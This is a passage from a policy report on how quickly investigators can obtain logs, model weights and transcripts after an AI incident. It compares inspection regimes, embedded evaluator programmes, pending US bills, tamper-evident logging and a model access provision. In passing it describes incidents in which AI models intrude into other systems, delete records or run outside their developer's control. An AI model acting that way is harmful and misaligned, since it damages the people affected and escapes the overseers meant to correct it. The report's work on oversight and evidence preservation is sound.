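If the claim is false, officials will take longer to say so than they would to confirm a true one. One matching file proves that a copy exists, but searching every server in one company's data centres can't rule out a copy in another's. At hour 24 of a false alarm, a careful official could say only that investigators had found no copy on the servers they had checked. Evidence against the claim accumulates slowly and is never complete, which is awkward when a government is using the claim to justify emergency measures.

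None of the four tracks can compel evidence from the government that made the announcement. That government could shorten the process by publishing the address of one server and the time it saw the model there. The cloud company could then check its records in minutes, and the developer's engineers would know where to look. An address reveals little about the government's methods, which it may have good reason to keep secret, and it could give the address to the cloud company privately.

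### The longest delays

The table ranks the delays by how long they could last. The companies can remove most of them by volunteering the evidence. The main exceptions are the technical work and the empty office.

| Delay | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors can't name a crime, so they can't get a warrant | No end date | Missing authority |
| The developer fights a state attorney general's subpoena | Up to two years | Court review |
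| An EU judge suspends the Commission's demand | About three months | Court review |
| The Commission prepares a fine for refusal | At least 21 days for the company's reply, and probably months | Legal deadline |
| California waits for a report, if one is due | 15 days from discovery | Legal deadline |
| Investigators learn to read the logs and rebuild the model's surroundings | One day to two weeks | Technical preparation |
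| New York waits for a report, if one is due | 72 hours from the developer's belief | Legal deadline |
| EU periods don't start until Monday | 54 hours | Legal deadline |
| Nobody at the AI Office works over the weekend | 24 hours | Staff |
| Officers miss the 22:00 cut-off for a search | Eight hours | Legal deadline |

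## Inspection powers in other fields that work within hours

In the January timeline, the AI Office could not compel anything before Monday. In other fields, some inspectors can enter a private company's premises on the day something goes wrong, or already work there. The table compares five inspection regimes.

| Regime | Legal basis | Notice | Time to entry or data | What the inspected party must keep ready |
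|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air accidents | 49 U.S.C. 1134 | None, beyond showing credentials and written authority | Entry on arrival; recorder data often within days | Flight recorders, maintenance records and wreckage |
| US nuclear plants | Atomic Energy Act and 10 CFR 50.70 | None | Immediate, because inspectors work on site | An office, employee-level access and an emergency data link |
| US banks | 12 U.S.C. 481, for national banks | None required, though routine examinations are usually announced | Immediate where examiners work on site | Books, records and staff to explain them |
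| EU competition inspections | Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 | None | Usually the same morning | Nothing special beforehand; administrator access on the day |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention | At least 12 hours | Up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | Entry points, visas and escorts |

### Flight recorders

A US airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The board keeps a team of specialists on call day and night, and they can enter the crash site without a judge's approval.

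On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. Divers recovered the airliner's two recorders the next day. Investigators were quoting altitudes from them within three days of the crash, but took about a year to establish the cause.

The NTSB could work this fast because aviation rules already required the plane to carry recorders. An airliner's data recorder keeps data from at least the last 25 hours of flight. The airline must also keep documents explaining how to convert the raw data into feet, knots and other units, so investigators don't have to work out the format themselves.

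Evidence can be lost even when the law requires a recorder. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the plane landed safely, so new sound overwrote the recording of the whole event. Later that year Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders.

The board also needs help from the companies it investigates. It makes the airline and the manufacturer "parties" to the investigation, and their engineers help interpret the evidence while the board keeps control of it. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers. Federal law bars the board from publishing cockpit recordings and keeps its reports out of damages lawsuits, so companies have less to fear from cooperating. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

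### Inspectors who are already inside

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require plants to give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identity and safety checks. Employees are not allowed to warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The agency has been rewriting its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025, so some of these details may change.

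Within an hour of declaring an alert or a worse emergency, a nuclear plant must also switch on a link that sends selected readings, such as temperatures and radiation levels, from its computers to the NRC's operations centre, which has staff at all hours. The link is in place before any emergency, and the plant must test it regularly.

Examiners at the largest American banks have similar access to people and records. A national bank's examiners may investigate all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination carries up to five years in prison. A bank can show an examiner legally privileged papers and still assert the privilege against anyone else, so its lawyers have less reason to withhold them.

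None of this guarantees that anyone will act on what the examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious the problems were and hadn't acted forcefully enough.

### Inspectors who arrive without warning

European Commission competition officials can arrive at a company's offices with a decision naming the subject of the inspection, and the company must let them in. If it refuses, national authorities must help the officials, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's approval for that help, and officials can get it in advance.

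Once inside, Commission officials can seal rooms and search laptops, servers and cloud accounts that staff can reach from the building. They can demand administrator access. If there is too much data to search on the spot, they can take a copy in a sealed envelope and finish in Brussels, with the company's representatives present. The speed of these inspections is a slightly misleading guide for AI incidents, because the Commission chooses the date and may have spent months preparing, while an AI investigator can't choose when an incident happens.

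A company can interfere with digital evidence while inspectors are in the building, as happened at a Czech energy group in November 2009. The inspectors had several email accounts blocked and set new passwords that only they knew. Someone in the company reset one of the passwords, and staff diverted incoming emails away from other blocked accounts. More than two years later, the Commission fined the group €2.5 million. In 2008, it had fined another energy company, E.ON, €38 million over a broken seal on a room.

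The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member country to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of the organisation that runs the inspections votes to stop it within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority.

The inspected country can then delay access for several days. It may dispute the boundary of the site, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave. The drafters could accept a delay of up to 108 hours because nerve agents often leave traces that a laboratory can detect weeks later, whereas an AI agent's deleted transcript may leave none.

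No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Countries may fear making a false accusation or prompting a retaliatory request. The organisation practises these inspections, but nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would keep to the timetable.

### Fast reports of digital incidents

China's cybersecurity reporting rule, in force since 1 November 2025, sets a one-hour deadline only for operators of critical information infrastructure. A 2023 draft made one hour the general deadline, and the rule is often described that way.

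| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| China's incident-reporting measures | Operators of critical information infrastructure | One hour |
| The same | Central government bodies | Two hours |
| The same | Other network operators | Four hours |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
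| EU NIS2 Directive | Providers of important services, such as energy and cloud computing | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| US bank regulators' rule | Banks | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred |

China's deadlines cover only incidents above a set level of seriousness. A company that hasn't yet found the cause can first report which system was affected, what happened and how it responded. All the rules in the table require companies to report incidents, but none automatically gives officials the logs. China's four-hour rule would still get a basic report to officials 68 hours before New York's RAISE Act does, if both periods began together.

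Under DORA, when a bank buys a computing service for a critical function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier. For instance, if a bank used an AI developer's model to approve payments, its supervisor might be able to inspect the relevant records at the developer, but couldn't use that right to search an unrelated research cluster.

### What would work for AI

All five regimes establish the right of entry in advance. For AI, that right would have to cover data wherever it is stored, since a developer may run one model in a dozen data centres, some belonging to other companies. An investigator inside one of them could still lack access to the account that holds the data. EU competition law partly deals with this by covering data that staff can reach from the premises. Such a right is harder to grant under American law, because AI developers need no licence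 comparable to the licences and charters that require nuclear plants and banks to accept inspection, and courts would probably not treat AI developers as a closely regulated industry.

A compulsory recorder for AI agents looks affordable. If a developer's internal agents process a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, thirty days of text would take up 120 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks. Protecting the logs is harder, because engineers, and perhaps the agents themselves, can alter them remotely, whereas a flight recorder is a sealed box that investigators can carry away. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record what models do as critical to security. Sending a hash of each hour's logs to an outside authority would expose later changes.

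Staff on call would be the easiest feature to copy. The NTSB's specialists can be at home while on call, which takes far fewer people than keeping staff at work around the clock. Keeping one post filled continuously takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before holidays. Having both a lawyer and an engineer always at work would therefore take about ten people, more than a quarter of the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

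Penalties for obstruction deter people only if investigators can detect the obstruction. Inspectors can see a broken seal the next morning. The inspectors at the Czech company noticed the tampering because they were there and knew which accounts they had blocked. In an AI inspection, investigators would want to block remote changes to the evidence before announcing the inspection, perhaps with the cloud provider's help.

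The NTSB's party system would suit an investigator who needs the developer's own search tools. One of the developer's engineers could type the commands while the investigator chose the searches and recorded the whole session. The engineer might still leave out a database the investigator had never heard of. A resident inspector would be more likely to notice the omission, having spent months learning where the company keeps its data.

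### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have voluntarily promised something close to resident inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators' tasks would include reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outside evaluators used to test mostly final models shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it.

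Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

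METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

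OpenAI gave its assessors narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope OpenAI set for each. He welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

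| Assessor | Scope | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions only in the agreed categories; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, in training, tests and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
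| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring, agreed in principle | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI may ask to remove any non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
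| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The Apollo team has six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's visit lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff can read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

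The model in the freight case was unreleased, so if Transluce found the transcript in which the model deleted the bookings, it could tell the committee but couldn't publish the result. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that the contractor had been on holiday that Tuesday, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

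According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

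*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible when a report describes a security hole that thieves could use, but it would be a poor rule for an incident that is still harming other companies, which might need the warning the same night.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic omit most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*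 (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that the company said it removed the evidence to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The right to redact any non-public information is much broader than the one Anthropic described in October, perhaps because METR began the work two months before that announcement. Readers of the report must trust METR about the missing evidence, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

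The assessment took 78 days because METR was answering a broad research question. An embedded team could search for one night's transcripts much faster. METR has some practice at this. IT之家 reports that METR read thousands of logs on company-supplied laptops when it helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

### If a company ends the arrangement

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also considers METR too small and too close to the company, and cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic announced its terms a month later. The agreed limits on redaction and METR's right to criticise them answer part of the complaint about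 independence, but Anthropic still controls the access.

Suppose the evaluators find the freight transcript at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the developer's lawyers decide at 7 p.m. to end the agreement. The company can disable the laptops and building passes within minutes. The evaluators could sue for breach of contract if the agreement required notice, but they would have lost little money, and a judge might not order the company to let them back in. The log could be gone by the time the court decided. A nuclear plant that locked out its resident inspector would be breaking federal rules, and the NRC could fine it or order it to shut down.

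A developer would still face consequences for ending the arrangement. Evaluators who can explain the limits of their work could say publicly that they had lost access, which would look terrible during an incident. According to IT之家, Anthropic devoted much of its presentation to investors in October to its safety measures, so ending METR's access before selling shares would be especially awkward. The FTC might also treat a broken public promise of access as deceptive. If a large developer had included the access in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, dropping it without changing the framework could bring a civil penalty. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

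A company may never need to go that far, because it can refuse a request for one more database or delay an interview. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the access they need or their findings have little influence on decisions.

The evaluators would still remember what they had seen. The FTC can demand testimony from outside testers as well as the developer, and a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from a valid demand. In the freight case, an evaluator who had lost her laptop could tell an investigator which cluster ran the test, what the transcript was called and when the company would normally delete it. The investigator could put those details in a preservation demand that evening.

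## Proposals for faster access to AI evidence

Embedded evaluators have access only as long as the developer allows it. Congress could make access compulsory, and its members proposed a series of AI safety bills in 2026, several within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Most would have officials test models before release or stop dangerous ones, but few would help an investigator who needs to read recent logs. None had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

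### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would help investigators the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would close the gap in the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident by counting loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of its weights, even if nobody had been hurt. A developer whose model had got into a hospital's network would have to tell the police within 24 hours of discovering the intrusion if lives were at imminent risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

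Developers would have to report to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Failing to report could cost a developer $1 million for each day of delay, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Under Secretary could also issue regulations requiring "any additional information" in these reports. That might include a list of the relevant transcripts and their hashes, or perhaps the transcripts themselves. A developer would object that a report is only a description. It could also cite Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

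Officials could get logs more directly through auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". On request, the verifier would get timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, then ask for the report and its supporting materials, which could include agent transcripts.

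This would be slow. The bill doesn't define "timely" in hours or set a deadline for the extra assessment. A developer that shut out its verifier would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill's list of punishable breaches omits the duty to give officials the supporting materials. If a developer refused to hand those over, the Attorney General would have to ask a court for an injunction. The first post-incident assessment might also not happen until 18 months after enactment, because the rules for licensing verifiers are due at 180 days and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives all this work to an official whose post it creates in a single line of its definitions.

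*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation and overrides state safeguards. States could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits or incident reporting. It's unclear whether the obligations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would count as "new". If they did, state attorneys general could no longer subpoena logs to check compliance with those laws, though they could still investigate ordinary fraud. They could also opt in to receive the federal reports.

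### Access before release

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, including the weights and the configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to run them. If the model later attacked someone and the NSA still had that access, the agency could start testing the same night instead of spending days or weeks rebuilding the software.

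The access duty in S. 5061 would apply only to models headed for market, so it wouldn't have covered the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. It also wouldn't cover logs, and incident reporting would be voluntary. After a seven-day period to comply, the fine for releasing a model without giving access would start at $100,000 a day. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July.

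In September, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz proposed a bill that would create an AI Safety Board, require access to models 45 days before release, and impose daily penalties. Opponents blocked it in the Senate that month. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz continued to argue that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens. Earlier access would give officials more time to test a model before release, but wouldn't get them incident records any sooner.

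An older bill by Senator Josh Hawley, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced models. Developers would have to give the programme whatever it needed on request, which could include code, training data and weights. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fines at $1 million a day or more. The bill would create a power to demand evidence, but that power would serve a testing programme, and the bill has been in committee since September 2025.

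None of these bills would give investigators access to a cloud provider's records. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress had a section on overseeing frontier models, chips and rented computing together, but the bill expired.

### Stopping a model without seeing its logs

Other proposals would let the government shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Neither account mentions a power to obtain evidence.

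Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when officials served it, without warning if the danger was too close to allow it, and could last 45 days. Disobeying the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could mean ten years in prison. But the section does not empower the Secretary to read logs, query the model or ask the cloud provider whether the servers have stopped.

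The Secretary might get evidence indirectly through the conditions for lifting an order, which the order must state. One condition could be that the developer gives evaluators access to its transcripts. A developer losing money every hour would probably agree, but it could argue that the section exists to reduce a danger and that handing over old transcripts doesn't make a model safer.

A bigger difficulty is that officials need evidence to use the power. If the developer asks for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and then has 30 days from the request to decide. So officials who suspended a model because of an anonymous post would have up to 40 days to find out whether it was true, using the same subpoenas and warrants as today.

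A shutdown can also destroy evidence, because chips lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, including any record of what an agent was doing at that moment. An order to stop a model should therefore require the developer to save that memory first, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating an AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it as early as mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text by 14 September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants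 developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. If the final bill requires this, the government might also gain some access to evidence.

### Disclosure, lawsuits and the White House accord

A bill from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The bill could give the FTC a clearer reason to demand logs, which it would need to check whether a disclosure was true, but it wouldn't necessarily make the demand faster.

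Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two proposals from October. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers. Lawsuits produce evidence, but the newspapers suing OpenAI waited about 20 months for readable logs. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a more radical plan for a permanent ban and a Cabinet-level Department of AI to police the industry.

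Developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Companies can follow it without waiting for a vote in Congress, but they can also stop at once. An official can cite the accord when asking for a log, though a company that refused wouldn't be committing an offence. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition including ARI (2026) wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wants compulsory, independent audits, and wants states to remain free to go further than Congress.

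| Proposal | Evidence it would reach | Who could demand it | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports; logs and systems, through a verifier | Under Secretary for AI Security | Reports in 24 or 72 hours; no deadline for logs | House committee |
| Warner's July bill | Weights and the software to run them | NSA | 21 days before release | Senate committee |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | The model | A government safety programme | 45 days before release | Blocked in September |
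| Hawley's bill | Code, training data and weights | Energy Department | On request | Senate committee since 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None described | – | – | Introduced in July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Possibly test access | Undecided | Unknown | No text by mid-September |
| White House accord | What companies volunteer | Nobody | No enforceable deadline | Signed in September |

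### Logs that reveal tampering

Faster access also depends on what the developer has ready before anyone asks. A tamper-evident log is one that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. The usual method links each record to the one before it:

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, record *n*)

Suppose someone at the developer in the freight case changes step 212 of the transcript on Wednesday. The hash of step 212 changes, and so does every hash after it. If the developer had been sending its latest hash to an outside custodian every minute, the altered transcript would not match the hash the custodian held from Tuesday night. It would match a hash first made on Friday, after the change.

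A refinement lets investigators check one transcript without opening the others. The software hashes the transcripts in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. To prove that a transcript was among a million, the developer shows about 20 intermediate hashes, totaling 640 bytes. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way, called Certificate Transparency logs, to catch fraudulent website certificates.

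If a law required such logs, a standard format and a minimum storage period, investigators would no longer have to rush to obtain logs before they were routinely deleted. They would also need less time to make sense of the files, which may now take them between a day and two weeks. At a trillion tokens a day, one computer could hash each day's logs in 67 minutes. A year of logs would take up about 1,460 terabytes and cost roughly $30,000 a month to store, at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month.

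The hashes can't help if the developer leaves an action out of the log or records a false one. This is a serious weakness, but a forger would have to decide what to falsify within a minute, before knowing which records an investigator will want or what the victim's own log contains. Privacy is a better reason to limit the law, because compulsory storage of every customer's conversations would end zero data retention. A first version should therefore cover only the developer's own tests and internal agents.

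### Hashes of weights, deposited in advance

The same custodian could hold a hash of every checkpoint the developer lets act as an agent. In the freight case, investigators could then confirm within an hour or so that the model they were testing was the one that ran on Tuesday. They wouldn't have to trust a version label or wait for the company to calculate hashes after the incident.

A developer that deposited hashes of eight two-terabyte checkpoints a day would need about four and a half hours of one computer's time to compute them. A hash can't be checked against a deleted file, so the law would also need to require developers to keep each checkpoint for a set period. Storing thirty days of these checkpoints would take 480 terabytes and cost just under $10,000 a month at the same price.

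Developers might worry that the timing of deposits would reveal their training progress to competitors. They could avoid this by sending one combined hash at the same time every day, whether or not anything had changed, though someone could then alter a checkpoint before that day's deposit. A stronger objection is that deposits won't help find an escaped copy, because compressing the weights changes the hash. Depositing hashes of the developer's standard compressed versions would help only if the thief was careless. Deposits are still worthwhile because their main purpose is to identify the model on the developer's own servers.

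California's Office of Emergency Services could add an optional field for hashes to its incident form without waiting for Congress. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### A room with everything already connected

A secure room at the developer's offices would have terminals with read-only access to logs and checkpoints, plus enough chips to run a model. Investigators would already have accounts and security clearances, so they could start work on arrival instead of negotiating a transfer or rebuilding the model's software elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act already allows a similar arrangement for yearly audits, in which a developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

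The main expense is the chips. Sixteen H200s, enough for a model with a trillion weights, would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. The developer could use them for other work and clear that work off them when investigators came.

The developer builds the room and decides what the terminals show, so investigators would not see a database that nobody connected. Deposited hashes would expose altered files, and surprise drills would help detect missing ones. Every few months, an official could pick a random minute and time how long the developer takes to produce records of everything its agents did in that minute. The law would also have to limit the developer's control over copying. The FRONTIER Act lets developers stop auditors from taking notes or removing material. That may be tolerable in a yearly audit, but an investigator would have no evidence to show a judge.

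### Somebody who answers the phone

The FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act both make large developers name three contacts, but neither requires that any of them be reachable at all hours. A duty officer would have to answer at any hour and have the authority to stop deletion and release files. The government needs one too, since an unstaffed office in Brussels adds a day to the January timeline. Six people sharing the job would each be on call for about nine weeks a year, mostly at home.

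An officer who can release evidence at any hour is an obvious target for forged requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had sent fake emergency requests to Apple and Meta the year before, and that both companies had handed over customer data. Someone could try the same trick to get a model's weights, so the officer should call the authority back on a registered number and check a digital signature, which adds a few minutes. Freezing logs before the check is complete is safe enough, because a hoax would only use up some disk space.

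### A judge on call

Congress could create an incident warrant modelled on *Marshall v. Barlow's*. This would remove the longest delay in the January timeline, which arises when nobody can name a crime. Congress could also give a dozen federal judges a few days' training in what logs and checkpoints are, so that one of them could always rule on a warrant application by telephone. The judges' salaries are already in the budget, so the extra cost would be small.

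Critics would say that a judge who hears only the government late at night will approve any request. The record of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears secret surveillance requests, supports them. The court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The government usually replies that officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications. A better answer is to let the developer argue its side by video while the logs are frozen.

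In the EU, a judge can suspend the Commission's demand for months. A rule that limited the suspension to the disputed files and required a decision on those files within days would remove most of the delay.

### Deadlines that depend on the danger

One deadline for every incident would be too slow for a model loose in a hospital and needlessly harsh for a minor one. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation already has two, eight hours and ten days. A law for AI could have three, all counted in hours from receipt, including weekends:

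| Situation | Freeze and hash | Named records | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life or critical infrastructure, or a model that may be running outside its developer's control | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| A break-in or theft of weights that seems to be over | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Any other suspected serious incident | 1 hour | 5 days | 10 days |

These suggested numbers are chosen to fit the transfer and preparation times of a developer that already has the logs and the room described above. Counting in hours avoids the 54 hours lost under the AI Act when a demand is made on a Friday. But engineers would have to drop their work, sometimes for a false alarm.

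Officials would be tempted to call everything an emergency, so the judge should check the category at the hearing and move the demand down a row if the facts don't support it. Early on, nobody may know how serious the incident is. A credible claim that a model is still running should put the demand in the first row, even if the claim later proves false, because a mistaken four-hour deadline does much less harm than a missed escape.

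### A model provision for access within 24 hours

If the FRONTIER Act passed as written, a state probably couldn't adopt a provision like this one, because the act would bar new state rules that make developers give outsiders access to weights or source code for an evaluation. Congress would have to pass the provision instead. The provision's deadlines follow the table's second row.

1. **Grounds.** The authority may act on specific facts that give reasonable grounds to suspect that a frontier model has caused serious harm, entered a system without permission or escaped its developer's control. *Investigators wouldn't have to name a crime, which may be impossible when no person directed the model.*
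2. **Models covered.** The provision applies to models in training, testing and internal use as well as those on sale. *The Hugging Face intrusion came mainly from a model that nobody could buy.*
3. **Holders covered.** It binds developers, cloud providers, data centres and outside testers. *The developer's account needs checking against records that the developer doesn't control.*
4. **Standing duties.** Large developers keep tamper-evident logs of their own agents for a year and the checkpoints those agents used for 30 days, and deposit the hashes with a custodian. *No deadline can recover a record that has already gone.*
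5. **Freeze.** Within one hour of a demand, the holder stops deletion, sends hashes of the relevant files and lists what it has lost. *A freeze reveals almost nothing, so it can safely come before a judge's decision.*
6. **Hearing.** A judge on call hears both sides by video and decides within six hours of the demand. *The Supreme Court's decision in* Patel *suggests that a company must have a chance to object before it complies.*
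7. **Delivery.** The holder provides the named records by hour 12, and the developer opens the model and its logs to evaluators by hour 24. *Forty transcripts can answer the urgent questions while evaluators prepare their tests.*
8. **Help.** The developer supplies decryption keys, readable formats and an engineer who knows the systems. *A search warrant gets officers into the building but doesn't make anyone explain the files.*
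9. **Weights.** Evaluators work on the developer's systems, and need a second order, with stronger reasons, to take a copy. *A court can't be sure of getting every copy back.*
10. **Shutdowns.** Before obeying an order to stop a model, the developer saves the contents of the chips' memory unless the delay would endanger someone. *Otherwise the emergency power could erase the evidence that justified it.*
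11. **Penalties.** Each missed deadline starts a daily fine that doubles until the holder complies. *Once a company has run up a fixed fine, it has no financial reason to stop stalling.*
12. **Limits.** Investigators may use the evidence only for the stated incident, a court officer keeps a record of every access, and a judge reviews the case within seven days. *Companies and their users need protection from officials who invent or exaggerate an emergency.*
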